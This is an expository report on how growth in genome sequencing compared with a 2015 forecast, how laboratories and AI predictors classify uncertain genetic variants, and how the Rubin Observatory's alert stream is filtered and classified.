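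The number of steps depends on the length of the read and hardly at all on the length of the genome. A 150-base read takes about 150 steps, so 600 million reads take about 90 billion, 20 million times fewer than the comparisons in the simple method. The index is also small, because the program stores only the last column, some running counts of each letter and a sample of the starting positions, and works out the rest. At two bits per base, the last column for the human genome takes 750 megabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

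This search finds only exact matches, while real reads contain errors and variants. Aligners therefore use the index to find places where part of a read matches exactly, then compare the rest letter by letter and allow some differences. This comparison is slower than the search, but the aligner makes it at only a few places per read.

### Compression and cloud computing

Alignment also makes the files easier to compress. The CRAM file format stores an aligned read's position and any differences from the reference instead of the read's full sequence. Quality scores vary more and are harder to compress, so some centers round them to a few values and accept the loss of detail.

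A program needs the reference sequence to open a CRAM file, and the European Nucleotide Archive runs a service that supplies it automatically. Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) report in *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* that the service had become so slow that some programs timed out. Changes to its network and caching made it 169 times faster.

Laboratories could save far more space by keeping the list of variants and deleting the reads. In *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?*, Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015) thought genomics could learn from particle physics, where experiments discard most raw data almost immediately. Deleting reads is less final than deleting collision data, because a laboratory that still has the DNA can sequence it again. But a variant list contains only what one program found, and nobody can reanalyze deleted reads with better software. Variant lists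 also work less well for cancer genomes, which often have many new rearrangements.

Moving the data is also slow. Sending one petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 93 days. With cloud computing, researchers can instead send a small program to the computers that hold the data and download only the results. Many still download the data itself. The European archive delivered 52 petabytes in 12 months. A newer option is to search an index. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* presents MetaGraph, software that has indexed a substantial part of the public archives, including more than 2.3 million samples from microbes, fungi, plants and animals.

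### What the 2015 forecast predicted

By 2015, the total amount of sequence data had been doubling about every seven months. Stephens and colleagues estimated that the world could sequence more than 35 petabases a year (a petabase is a million billion bases). If the doubling continued, they expected output to approach a million petabases a year by 2025. They also considered slower doubling times of 12 and 18 months, which work out to about 36,000 and 3,600 petabases a year by 2025.

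"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?", a 2015 paper, estimated that between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes could be sequenced by 2025. A quarter of people in rich countries and an eighth elsewhere might have their genomes sequenced. Storing the human genomes alone would take 2 to 40 exabytes (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes), while astronomy was expected to need 1 exabyte a year and YouTube 1 to 2. The paper concluded that genomics would match or exceed the most demanding of these fields.

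Other forecasts were also high. In 2019, the geneticist Ewan Birney and colleagues expected healthcare systems to have sequenced more than 60 million patients by 2025 (Nicolaus, 2019, *National Genomic Data Initiatives*).

### How many genomes there are

There is no official count of whole genomes sequenced worldwide. Broad Institute's *Genomics Platform* put the total at nearly one million in 2018. Among the largest collections, All of Us, a US government research program, released 535,000 genomes in June 2026 (The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026)). The Alliance for Genomic Discovery, an industry project, had completed 250,000 by March 2025 (Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Alliance for Genomic Discovery completes 250000 whole genomes to accelerate drug discovery* (2025)).

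Larger totals usually include people whose genomes have not been fully sequenced. House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood found in *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives* that 69 projects had together added 14.6 million people since 2020. Some of these projects check only selected positions in the genome, and others sequence only the exome, the 1.5% of the genome that codes for proteins. The largest exome collection described in the paper, at the company Regeneron, covers about 2 million people.

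The sequencers' total output gives an upper limit on the number of whole human genomes sequenced. In 2025, Illumina's machines generated the equivalent of more than ten human genomes a minute, or about 5.3 million a year, according to the company's *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2026). Illumina has roughly 80% of the market, according to Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024), so all manufacturers' machines together might have produced the equivalent of 6.6 million. Ten years at that rate would give 66 million genomes, but output was lower in the earlier years, and much of the capacity went to cancer tests, prenatal tests, bacteria and other work. The true number of whole human genomes is probably in the millions, well below the bottom of the forecast range.

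Illumina does not say how many times it assumes each genome is read. At 30-fold coverage, 6.6 million genomes come to about 600 petabases. If Illumina assumed each genome was read only once, its 2025 output would have been 16 petabases, which is implausible because it is less than half the world's capacity ten years earlier.

| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes sequenced in total | 100 million to 2 billion | Probably millions |
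| Petabases sequenced per year | 3,600 to about 1 million | About 600 |

These estimates imply that output doubled roughly every two and a half years after 2015, more slowly than computing power under Moore's law. The 2015 figure is for capacity, and some machines may have been idle, so actual output could have grown somewhat faster.

The archives also grew more slowly than the forecast. The main US archive of raw reads held 3.6 petabases in 2015. Doubling every seven months would have taken it to about 4,500 petabases by 2021, but *Essential nucleic acid omics* reports that it added only 25.6 petabases between 2012 and 2021. China's archive held about a tenth of an exabyte in August 2025, made up of 83 petabytes of its own data and 21 petabytes from the international archives, according to *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center*.

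Public archives hold only part of the world's sequencing data. If laboratories had kept all 600 petabases from 2025, the data would take up 150 petabytes at the forecast's conversion of four bases to a byte. Quality scores would add to this, but the total would probably still be well below the exabyte or more a year that the forecast gave for YouTube and for astronomy.

### Why the forecast was too high

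Stephens and colleagues extrapolated from the growth rate in years when laboratories were adopting a new kind of machine. They also wrote that the cost of sequencing a genome, then about $1,000, would have to fall by at least another factor of 10 to 100 before anyone could sequence hundreds of millions of people. By 2025, Illumina's price had fallen only fivefold.

Demand was probably too low as well. Most people need their inherited genome sequenced only once, if at all, while internet users have a reason to go online every day. Many variants still have uncertain significance, which limits what a healthy person can learn from the result. Public funding is not guaranteed either. All of Us published its half million genomes just as its budget was cut by 72%.

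The storage forecast failed mainly because the genome count was wrong. The forecast of 2 exabytes for 100 million genomes, or 40 exabytes for 2 billion, allowed a reasonable 20 gigabytes per genome. The paper was right that researchers would need better compression, cloud computing and large collections linked to health records.

### Storage and processing as bottlenecks

Storage and basic processing have not limited the pace of human genomics at the data volumes produced so far. UMGC's sequencer aligned reads on the instrument itself in 2025, and the center offers variant calling as part of its service. UMGC is a well-equipped laboratory, though, and smaller ones may have more trouble. Yuan and colleagues still call scale a central challenge for their archive. Sequencing did not reach the forecast volume, so nobody knows whether the archives could have coped with 100 million genomes.

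Cheaper sequencing also makes other costs a larger share of the total. If Human Longevity paid $60 for the chemicals, getting them free would cut its $599 price by at most 10% if nothing else changed. Front Line Genomics points out that the costs of labor, data management and analysis need not fall with the cost of sequencing. It asks whether data scientists can keep up with a new Roche machine that reads seven genomes an hour. Software can align the reads and list the variants, but the list does not show which of its several million entries, if any, cause disease.

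## Genetic variants that can be read but not interpreted, 2010 to 2026

In 2010, the geneticist Elaine Mardis warned that a human genome might soon cost $1,000 to sequence and $100,000 to analyze. She had just attended a meeting where several teams described finding the genetic cause of a patient's illness. Each team had needed biologists, computer specialists, geneticists, pathologists, physicians, nurses and genetic counselors. She doubted that hospitals could assemble such a team for every patient, and did not expect its work to get cheaper as fast as sequencing.

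Sequencing now costs well under $1,000, but routine analysis never came close to $100,000. The blog post *congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (ddgenome, 2012) argued that people who quoted figures that high were confusing research with clinical work. Later figures support this. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* added up every expense at a British public laboratory that handled 399 samples a year. A rare-disease case, with three samples, cost £7,050, about 70% of which went on sequencing materials. Everything else, including equipment, staff, data analysis and the written report, came to little more than £2,000.

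Mardis had also pointed out that scientists had complete information about the effects of mutations for relatively few genes. A laboratory can therefore list a patient's variants cheaply and still not know whether any of them explains the illness.

### From five million variants to a few

Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) surveyed the genomes of about 900,000 adults in Britain and the United States in *The average individual genome*. A typical genome differs from the reference sequence in 4.3 to 5.3 million places. Nearly all these differences are old and inherited by many people. Only about 61 are new, meaning neither parent has them.

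| Variants in a typical genome | Number |
|---|---|
| All single-letter changes and short insertions or deletions | 4.3–5.3 million |
| Rare (frequency below 1%) | about 70,000–85,000 |
| In protein-coding sequence, common or rare | 21,000–26,000 |
| In protein-coding sequence and predicted to alter the protein | about 10,000–12,000 |
| Rare, in a known disease gene, and listed as uncertain | about 50 |
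| Rare, in a known disease gene, and listed as disease-causing | 1–3 |

A laboratory looking for the cause of a rare disease usually sets aside common variants first, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare and severe illness by itself. This removes about 98% of the variants. There are exceptions. For example, a variant linked to hemochromatosis, an iron-overload disease, has a frequency of 7–8% among British participants of European ancestry.

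The laboratory then looks for variants likely to affect a protein, such as missense variants, which replace one of the protein's building blocks, called amino acids, with another, and loss-of-function variants, which disable one copy of the gene. Wright and colleagues counted 4,262 genes with at least moderate evidence of causing a single-gene disease, and the laboratory concentrates on those that match the patient's symptoms.

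Sequencing the parents can shorten the list further. If a child has a severe disease and the parents are healthy, a variant that neither parent carries is a strong candidate for the cause, and a person typically has only one such variant in protein-coding sequence.

Even a variant already known to cause disease may not explain a patient's illness. The adults in the survey, who were not chosen for having any disease, carried one to three such variants on average. Most of these were in genes that cause disease only when both copies are damaged.

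### How a laboratory judges one variant

In 2015, two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology, published joint rules for classifying variants. The rules use five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing).

Many laboratories apply the rules by adding points for evidence that a variant is harmful and subtracting points for evidence that it is harmless. Under the thresholds in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a variant scoring 10 or more is classified as pathogenic, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 as uncertain, and below 0 as likely benign or benign.

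The points are a logarithmic measure of probability. The standard version assumes that a variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic and that each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. With n points, the probability is

P = 2.08ⁿ / (2.08ⁿ + 9).

Six points give 90%, the rules' target for "likely pathogenic". Zero points leave the probability at 10%.

Most of the evidence comes from four sources:

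- **Population frequency.** A variant that is more common than the disease could explain is probably harmless. Absence from population databases once earned 2 points, but 3billion's *How AI Prediction Tools Are Changing Rare Disease Diagnosis* explains that many expert panels now give 1.
- **Family and symptoms.** The case is stronger if affected relatives carry the variant and healthy ones do not, if it is new in the patient, or if the symptoms closely match the gene.
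- **Laboratory tests.** Researchers can measure whether the altered protein or gene still works in cells.
- **Computer prediction.** The 2015 rules gave 1 point for any prediction of harm. Since an update in 2022, the points have depended on the score, up to a maximum of 4.

A hypothetical patient has an inherited heart disease and a missense variant in a gene known to cause it. REVEL, a widely used program, predicts whether the variant is harmful by combining the results of older predictors into a score between 0 and 1.

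| Evidence | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequency | Absent from the databases | +1 |
| Symptoms | Closely match the gene | +1 |
| Family | No relatives tested | 0 |
| Laboratory test | None available | 0 |
| Computer prediction | REVEL score of 0.80 | +2 |
| Total | Uncertain | +4 |

Four points correspond to a 68% probability that the variant is the cause, but the laboratory has to report it as uncertain. If a strong laboratory test worth 4 points showed that the variant disables the protein, the total would rise to 8 and the probability to 97%. If an equally strong test showed that the protein works normally, the total would fall to 0, and the variant would still be uncertain because the test would only cancel out the other evidence.

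In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked clinical laboratories to classify 30 variants under a draft of the next version of the rules. One missense variant had 5 points, and 27 of its 29 classifications were "uncertain". The laboratories mostly applied the rules consistently, with more than 90% agreement on the broad class for 28 of the 30 variants, so better training in the rules would probably not remove much of the uncertainty.

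### Two million uncertain variants

Laboratories share their classifications through ClinVar, a public US database. In December 2025 it held about 4 million variants, according to Wright and colleagues. About 2 million were of uncertain significance and about 300,000 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Missense variants are the hardest to judge. According to Tejura and colleagues, more than 90% of missense variants in about 4,000 disease genes are of uncertain significance.

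*ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* found that the number of uncertain variants in 24 cancer genes rose by 52% between March 2022 and March 2024. Their share stayed at 77%, so the new data enlarged the database without making a typical entry more informative. Many variants are so rare that evidence from patients accumulates slowly. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), reports that only one laboratory has submitted a classification for 78% of ClinVar's variants. Most of these variants have probably been found in only one person.

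Few variants of uncertain significance (VUS) change class. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) covers 151,368 variants at four American laboratories over two to seven years. Only 2.6% of the uncertain ones moved out of that class. One reason is that the laboratories did not re-evaluate most of them. At the two laboratories with full records, 12% and 25% of the variants evaluated at least twice changed class or subclass. Laboratories may have chosen to recheck the variants most likely to change, so the rates for all variants would probably be lower. But the difference suggests that limited staff time is part of why so few are reclassified.

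Other groups report higher rates. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* reports that laboratories had reclassified 20% of about 1,000 uncertain variants in patients at risk of breast cancer by December 2023. Yuya Kobayashi of the testing company Invitae, interviewed in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, puts the rate at about one in ten, based on more than two million variants over eight years.

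Of the uncertain variants that are reclassified, 75% to 95% move toward benign, according to Mighton and colleagues. Most reclassifications therefore rule out a possible cause of a patient's disease without finding the actual cause. This is still useful because patients and doctors sometimes treat an uncertain result as a diagnosis.

The rules for classifying variants may cause some of the uncertainty. Kobayashi's group found that new data confirmed Invitae's "likely" classifications 99.9% of the time, although the rules require only 90% confidence. Some variants in the uncertain class must therefore already meet the 90% target. Laboratories could classify these variants by being less cautious, but they would make more mistakes.

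Patients of non-European ancestry tend to have more variants classified as uncertain in ClinVar and fewer classified as pathogenic. Scientists have sequenced fewer people from their populations, so a variant that is common and harmless among them may look rare.

The share of patients who get a diagnosis from sequencing depends on the disease and on how doctors select patients. The pilot of Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project found a diagnosis for about 25% of its rare-disease patients. A British and Irish study of children with severe developmental disorders found one for about 41%. In *Diagnostic Yield and Genotype–Phenotype Overlap in Pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder Patients*, a study of 60 children with autism, the laboratory's first report identified a diagnosis for only 8% and an uncertain variant in 50%. Reanalyzing the same data with more clinical information raised the share with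 a diagnosis to 15%.

Resolving uncertain variants would help some of the remaining patients, but perhaps not many. *The new frontier of newborn screening* describes a study of newborns in which reclassifying variants raised the share with a diagnosis from 30.2% to 33.0%. In other patients, the cause may be a type of variant that short reads miss or a gene not yet linked to the disease.

### Predicting the effect of a variant

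AI predictors can score a variant that nobody has seen before. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, adapts the protein-structure program AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it to distinguish variants that are common in humans and other primates from variants that nobody has observed, on the reasoning that natural selection tends to remove harmful variants, so the common ones are mostly harmless. AlphaMissense gives each of the 71 million possible human missense variants a score from 0 to 1. DeepMind set the cutoffs so that about 90% of calls on known ClinVar variants would be right. With these cutoffs, the program classifies 57% of possible missense variants as likely benign, 32% as likely pathogenic and 11% as ambiguous.

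AlphaMissense does not cover the 99% of the genome that does not code for protein, some of which controls when and where genes are active. In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, a model trained on thousands of laboratory data sets on human and mouse cells. It takes a stretch of up to a million bases and predicts, for many cell types, how active the genes are, how the cell edits their RNA copies and which parts of the DNA are accessible. Researchers run it with and without a variant, and the difference between the two predictions is the variant's estimated effect.

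In September 2026, DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains ready-made predictions for 9 billion single-letter variants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease research*. These variants are all three possible changes at each of 3 billion positions. Experts warned researchers to treat the predictions with caution, according to Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*. Even a perfect prediction that a variant halves a gene's activity in liver cells would not show whether a person who carries it will become ill.

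In 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model similar to a language model. It learned to predict the next base in a sequence from about 9 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. If a variant makes a sequence much less probable according to the model, natural selection has probably tended to remove such changes. Evo 2's developers reported more than 90% accuracy in distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful variants in BRCA1, a gene that strongly affects the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

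Several older predictors were trained on ClinVar's labels, which makes them hard to test fairly. Laboratories had often used predictors when assigning those labels, so a new predictor could score well partly by matching the output of earlier ones. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, trained their predictor, FuncVEP, on laboratory measurements of what variants do rather than on clinical labels. They gathered the measurements from a database of large experiments, the scientific literature and the notes that laboratories attach to ClinVar entries.

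Geno'X's summary of the work, *Missense variant interpretation* (2026), reports that FuncVEP outperformed 48 existing predictors, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical tests and from 78.8% to 84.6% on laboratory measurements. At 92.4% accuracy, a program that labeled all 2 million uncertain variants would get about 150,000 wrong. The true number would probably be higher, because test sets consist of variants that somebody was able to classify.

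Under the current rules, a prediction counts for at most 4 points, which is too few to classify a variant as likely pathogenic without other evidence but enough to classify one as likely benign, which requires only −1. The draft rules may give predictions more weight. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, all 25 classifications of one missense variant were "likely pathogenic", with 8 points from predictive data alone. ClinGen, the US-funded program that maintains the pilot's software, states that the draft is not for clinical use.

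*A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* applied a classifier without such limits to 40,894 uncertain variants in hereditary cancer genes and labeled 19,393 of them (47%) pathogenic or likely pathogenic. It attributes this high share to doctors mostly testing patients who already have a suspected hereditary cancer, which makes harmful variants common in the data. But most of the uncertain variants that laboratories have reclassified also came from patients, and the great majority moved toward benign. The classifier's harmful labels lack laboratory or family evidence, and many are probably wrong.

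### Measuring every possible change

Researchers can also make every possible single-letter change in a gene and test them all in cells at once, so that the results are ready when a patient is found to have one of those variants. In 2018, researchers tested almost 4,000 changes in BRCA1 this way. Tejura and colleagues have since measured 62,215 variants in 10 genes, mostly with two methods.

In saturation genome editing, researchers start with human cells that have only one copy of each chromosome and need the chosen gene to survive. They use gene editing to put a different variant into each cell, grow the cells together for about two weeks, and sequence the gene at the beginning and end. If a variant disables the gene, the cells that carry it die or grow slowly. A simple score is

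score = log₂ (share of cells at the end / share at the start).

If a variant's share falls from 0.04% to 0.01%, its score is −2. A harmless variant keeps about the same share and scores close to 0. Researchers compare each score with those of variants whose effects are predictable, such as changes that leave the protein the same or cut it short. Tejura and colleagues tested 33,280 single-letter changes in seven genes this way, including part of BRCA2, another breast cancer gene. The method found 94% to 97% of the known harmful variants, and 93% to 97% of the variants it flagged were harmful.

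The other method, VAMP-seq, measures how much of a protein a cell contains. Researchers attach a fluorescent protein to each version of the protein they are studying. Cells usually break down badly folded proteins, so cells with those versions glow less. A machine sorts the cells by brightness, and sequencing shows which variants are in each group. The team used this method to measure 28,935 variants in three genes. It works because many harmful missense variants make a protein unstable, but it misses variants that stop a protein from working without making it unstable.

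Both methods count cells by sequencing their DNA, so cheaper sequencing has helped with the problem it made larger.

The team added published measurements for 30 more genes, bringing its data to 255,354 variants in 40 genes. It converted the measurements into points by comparing them with those for variants of known effect, then added points from REVEL. It used no evidence from families, symptoms or population frequency.

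ClinVar listed 16,115 uncertain variants in these genes. The two kinds of evidence were enough to classify 12,135 of them, or 75%. Of the total, 69% were classified as benign or likely benign and 6% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The team also classified 62% of 90,530 possible missense variants that nobody had yet reported in a person.

To check the method, the team applied it to 10,228 variants that laboratories had already classified. Its results matched the laboratories' for 69% of the variants, were uncertain for 30% and were the opposite for 67 variants, or 0.66%. That low rate is encouraging, but 62 of the 67 were known harmful variants classified as benign, which is the more dangerous mistake. Some of the agreement could also have been circular, since the laboratories may have used some of the same evidence. The team therefore also tested the method on 194 variants whose classifications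 did not depend on laboratory or prediction evidence. The error rate was 2% to 3%, although this sample was small and consisted mostly of harmful variants.

About 5% of the new benign classifications relied on a single piece of weak evidence worth −1 point. The current rules accept this, but Tejura and colleagues warn that evidence this weak would miss about 40% of harmful variants. The laboratories that piloted the draft rules had similar doubts. For four of the 30 classifications, more than a fifth of the people who made the classification objected to it, and three of those four were "likely benign" on a total of −1 point.

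Some variants may stay uncertain even after a good measurement because their effect is intermediate. A yes-or-no label does not suit a variant that raises the risk of cancer only moderately, for example. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* reports on 70 variants that leave the BRCA2 protein working, but less well than normal. ClinVar consistently listed 42 of them as uncertain. The researchers classified 18 of these and left 24 uncertain.

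### Which remedy resolves more variants

The 40-gene study shows what evidence was available for each variant that it reclassified:

| Evidence available | Became benign or likely benign | Became pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and prediction | 7,223 | about 780 |
| Measurement only | 3,039 | about 170 |
| Prediction only | 922 | 0 |

Measurement alone resolved about 3,200 variants, three and a half times as many as prediction alone. The zero follows from the 4-point limit. The first row does not show which kind of evidence mattered more, because some variants had both and needed only one.

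Replacing REVEL with AlphaMissense raised the share of uncertain variants resolved from 75% to 79%, but also the rate of opposite answers from 0.66% to 1.14%. The newer predictor made only a small difference where measurements already existed. Of the 3,980 variants that remained uncertain, a third had measurements that contradicted the predictions, and more than half lacked a measurement, a prediction or both.

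The comparison favors measurement because the team chose genes that already had measurements. These 40 genes are about 1% of those used in medicine, and the 12,135 resolved variants are about 0.6% of the 2 million in ClinVar. By contrast, predictions already exist for nearly every gene. Kobayashi reports that machine learning applied to existing data was the largest cause of reclassification at Invitae. New patient and public data accounted for 30% of reclassifications, and family or RNA tests done to resolve a variant accounted for 10%. Invitae developed these machine-learning tools and sells the tests, so it has an interest in the result. But *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (2023), a study of about 1.6 million people, found that clinical evidence contributed most.

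Measurement therefore works better for genes that researchers have tested, but prediction currently covers many more. Prediction also depends on measured data. AlphaGenome and FuncVEP were trained directly on laboratory measurements, and AlphaMissense builds on a program trained on measured protein structures. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA sequences, but its developers still needed the BRCA1 experiments to find out how well it worked.

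Laboratories also need variants of known effect to decide how many points to give a prediction, and the conversion from score to points can't be the same for every gene. REVEL gives unusually high scores throughout MSH2, a gene linked to colon cancer, so the general conversion counted some harmless variants' scores as evidence of harm. Tejura and colleagues corrected this with a conversion specific to MSH2, but only 8 of their 40 genes had enough variants of known effect for a separate conversion. Better AI could extract more from each measurement, but researchers still have to make the measurements for most genes. The team says that completing this work will require data on thousands of genes and cheaper experiments that capture more kinds of effect.

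A new classification also has to reach the patient. *Imprecision medicine* (2025), a review of the records of 5,158 patients in Seattle, found systematic gaps in how laboratories and clinics report uncertain variants and later changes to their classification. One comment in the Brotman Baty Institute's account of the study, also titled *Imprecision medicine*, is that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility".

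### From a harmful variant to an explanation

A correct "pathogenic" label may be enough for a diagnosis, but it does not explain how the variant causes disease. Vanderbilt University's *Machine learning reveals how genetic variants disrupt a cardiac ion channel* (2026) points out that harmful-looking variants can disrupt a protein in very different ways.

Tejura and colleagues found an example in factor IX, a blood-clotting protein whose absence causes hemophilia B. In their cell test, 39.5% of missense variants reduced the amount of factor IX that cells released, but the test could not show whether the cells had destroyed the missing protein or kept it inside. Microscope images suggested that 14 of these variants left the protein stuck on its way out of the cell. Another variant apparently stopped the protein from entering the export route, so the cell broke it down. A drug that stabilizes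 the protein might help with the first kind of variant but probably not with the second.

A variant can take much longer to explain when it lies outside the protein-coding sequence. In 2007, geneticists comparing the DNA of tens of thousands of people found that adults with two copies of a common variant in the gene FTO weighed about 3 kilograms more, on average, than adults with none. The variant is in a non-coding part of the gene. Researchers suspected that FTO itself affected weight and spent years studying what it does.

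In 2014, a team showed that this stretch of DNA physically touches another gene, IRX3, hundreds of thousands of bases away. The next year, researchers traced an effect to a single base. A protein normally attaches to the DNA there and keeps IRX3 and a neighboring gene, IRX5, less active, but the risk version prevents it from attaching. The extra gene activity makes cells that develop into fat cells store more fat and burn less of it for heat. When the researchers edited that one base in cells from people with the risk version, heat production recovered. This explanation took eight years to find, and it may be incomplete, because the same DNA also seems to affect genes in the brain.

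AlphaGenome is designed to predict this kind of long-range effect, so it might shorten the search for the right gene and cell type. Researchers would still have to edit the DNA and observe the effect. Better predictors can also reveal more associations that need explaining. For example, Kayaalp and colleagues used FuncVEP to find 210 new associations between genes and traits in two large health databases.

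Scientists lack even a basic description of what many genes do. Wright and colleagues counted 4,262 of the 19,871 human protein-coding genes as causes of single-gene disease, which leaves about 15,600. Many of those have well-understood functions, so the number of poorly understood genes is smaller and depends on the definition. Catalogs of human proteins list somewhat more than 1,000 with no known function, while a US program on neglected drug targets put more than a quarter of all human proteins in its least-studied group.

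The ACMG statement advises laboratories to report a variant in a gene with no established link to disease only when the gene is a strong candidate and the variant looks harmful. Establishing the link usually requires other patients with similar symptoms and damaging variants in the same gene. For a very rare disease, those patients may live in different countries, and their doctors can find one another only if their laboratories share the data.

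## Millions of sky alerts and too few telescopes to follow them, 2018 to 2026

A laboratory can return to an uncertain genetic variant years later because inherited DNA hardly changes, but a supernova fades within weeks or months. Astronomers who want to identify one have to point a second telescope at it soon after a survey finds it. Since 2018, surveys have become much better at finding such objects, but the capacity to examine them has grown more slowly.

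### How a survey finds what has changed

The earlier image that Rubin Observatory subtracts from each new one is a template, which its software builds by combining several images of the same area taken through the same color filter. The air blurs every exposure by a different amount, so the software aligns the two images and adjusts one to match the sharpness of the other. It then subtracts, pixel by pixel:

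difference = new image − matched template.

Stars and galaxies that have not changed cancel out. A new supernova remains as a bright dot, even if its galaxy outshone it in the original image.

Many detections are false. If every pixel varied independently, chance alone would produce roughly 900 false detections in each of Rubin's 3.2-billion-pixel images, even at a threshold of 5σ above the noise. Badly matched stars and cosmic rays (charged particles that hit the camera) add more.

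*The DESI Transients Survey* (Hall, Palmese and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removes false detections from a survey smaller than Rubin's. A neural network rejects dots that look like artifacts. Software then uses two catalogs to discard anything at the position of a known star. Finally, Hall looks at how the brightness of each remaining object has changed and chooses which ones to report. The survey covers about 100 square degrees, which Rubin can photograph in about ten exposures, so nobody could inspect all of Rubin's detections this way.

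Each detection that Rubin's software accepts becomes an alert. The alert gives the object's position, the time, the brightness and earlier measurements of the same spot. It also includes three small images: the template, the new image and the difference between them.

### From the Zwicky Transient Facility to Rubin

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey camera in California, began regular observations in 2018 and became the model for Rubin's alert system. Kocevski, Margutti and colleagues (2026), in *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper*, expect Rubin to produce 10 to 20 times as many alerts as ZTF, while Magill, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, expect about 100 times as many.

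Rubin issued its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of February 24, 2026, according to Groff and Suter's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine* (2026). They expect the number to reach 7 million a night. The ten-year survey officially began on June 30, as the US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced.

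The nightly rate in late November was probably still well below 7 million. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports 23,301 good detections from 17 processed exposures, or about 1,370 each. Rubin takes an exposure about every 40 seconds, so a ten-hour night at that rate would yield about 1.2 million detections. This estimate is rough because the telescope had just reopened after a cooling fault closed it for eleven nights, and it took most of that week's images through its reddest filter, where sky glow hides faint objects.

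### One alert through a broker

Astronomers rarely read the alert stream directly. They use brokers, software services that sort and filter it. Seven brokers receive every Rubin alert, and two others work with part of the stream. Kowalski, the system that handled ZTF's alerts, reached its limit at about a million alerts a night, so a team at Caltech wrote a faster replacement called BOOM, which removed that bottleneck.

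Suppose Rubin photographs a distant galaxy and a new dot appears near its edge. The alert goes out within about two minutes. A broker checks the position against catalogs and finds the galaxy but no known star or asteroid there, so the dot is likely a supernova.

A machine-learning program then estimates what kind of object it is. At first it has only the images and one or two brightness measurements. As Rubin returns to the same area over the following nights, the program can use the light curve, a record of how the brightness changes over time. A type Ia supernova typically brightens for less than three weeks and then fades more slowly, changing color as it does.

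An astronomer who studies supernovae has set a filter for objects that are near a galaxy, still brightening and probably type Ia. The new object passes, so the broker forwards the alert to the astronomer's software, which displays the data and can request time on another telescope. In an example from Rubin Observatory, a sample alert led to follow-up observations in 12 minutes.

Some objects, such as active galactic nuclei, look like supernovae at first. In these nuclei, matter falling into a giant black hole glows with varying brightness. A nucleus near Rubin's detection limit may repeatedly brighten past it and cause a new alert each time. An infrared catalog can identify many of these nuclei, but it misses most of the faint ones.

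Magill and colleagues therefore compare the first detection with the object's own history. They divide its brightness by the standard deviation of the earlier measurements and, separately, by their mean. If the standard deviation was 1 unit and a supernova then appears at 20 units, the first ratio is 20. If the standard deviation was already 10 units because the galaxy's nucleus was varying, a flare of the same brightness gives a ratio of 2. The team tested such rules on 2,236 labeled objects from ZTF and 10,178 simulated Rubin light curves. The rules can still fail for a real supernova in a galaxy whose nucleus was already active.

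### How accurate the classifications are

Truong, Aldering and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* that programs that classify supernovae from their early brightness are right about 85% of the time. In surveys limited by brightness, about three quarters of the transients that pass basic quality checks are type Ia, so a program that labeled everything type Ia would already be right about 75% of the time on such a sample.

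Full light curves allow better classification into broad types. But *ABC-SN* (Fortino, Bianco and colleagues, 2025) reports that no program using brightness alone can distinguish between the types of supernova produced by stars that had lost their outer layers, such as Ib and Ic.

ABC-SN is a neural network that classifies supernovae from their spectra. It found about 88% of the normal type Ia spectra in its test set, and about 95% of its type Ia labels were correct. An earlier program, DASH, had been tested partly on spectra of supernovae that were also in its training data, which made it seem more accurate than it was. Fortino and colleagues retrained DASH without this overlap before comparing the two.

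Neural networks are also much faster than the standard method of comparing each spectrum with a library of examples, which takes about six seconds per spectrum with a library of 1,000. But the standard method would still need only 17 hours of computing to classify 10,000 spectra. Automation may save astronomers many hours of checking, but it does not produce more spectra to classify.

### Why astronomers still need spectra

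Astronomers report new transients to an international register, the Transient Name Server. Hall and colleagues say that only about 12% of the objects on it have a classification, and they consider the rest of little scientific value. About 40% of the objects have no public brightness measurements.

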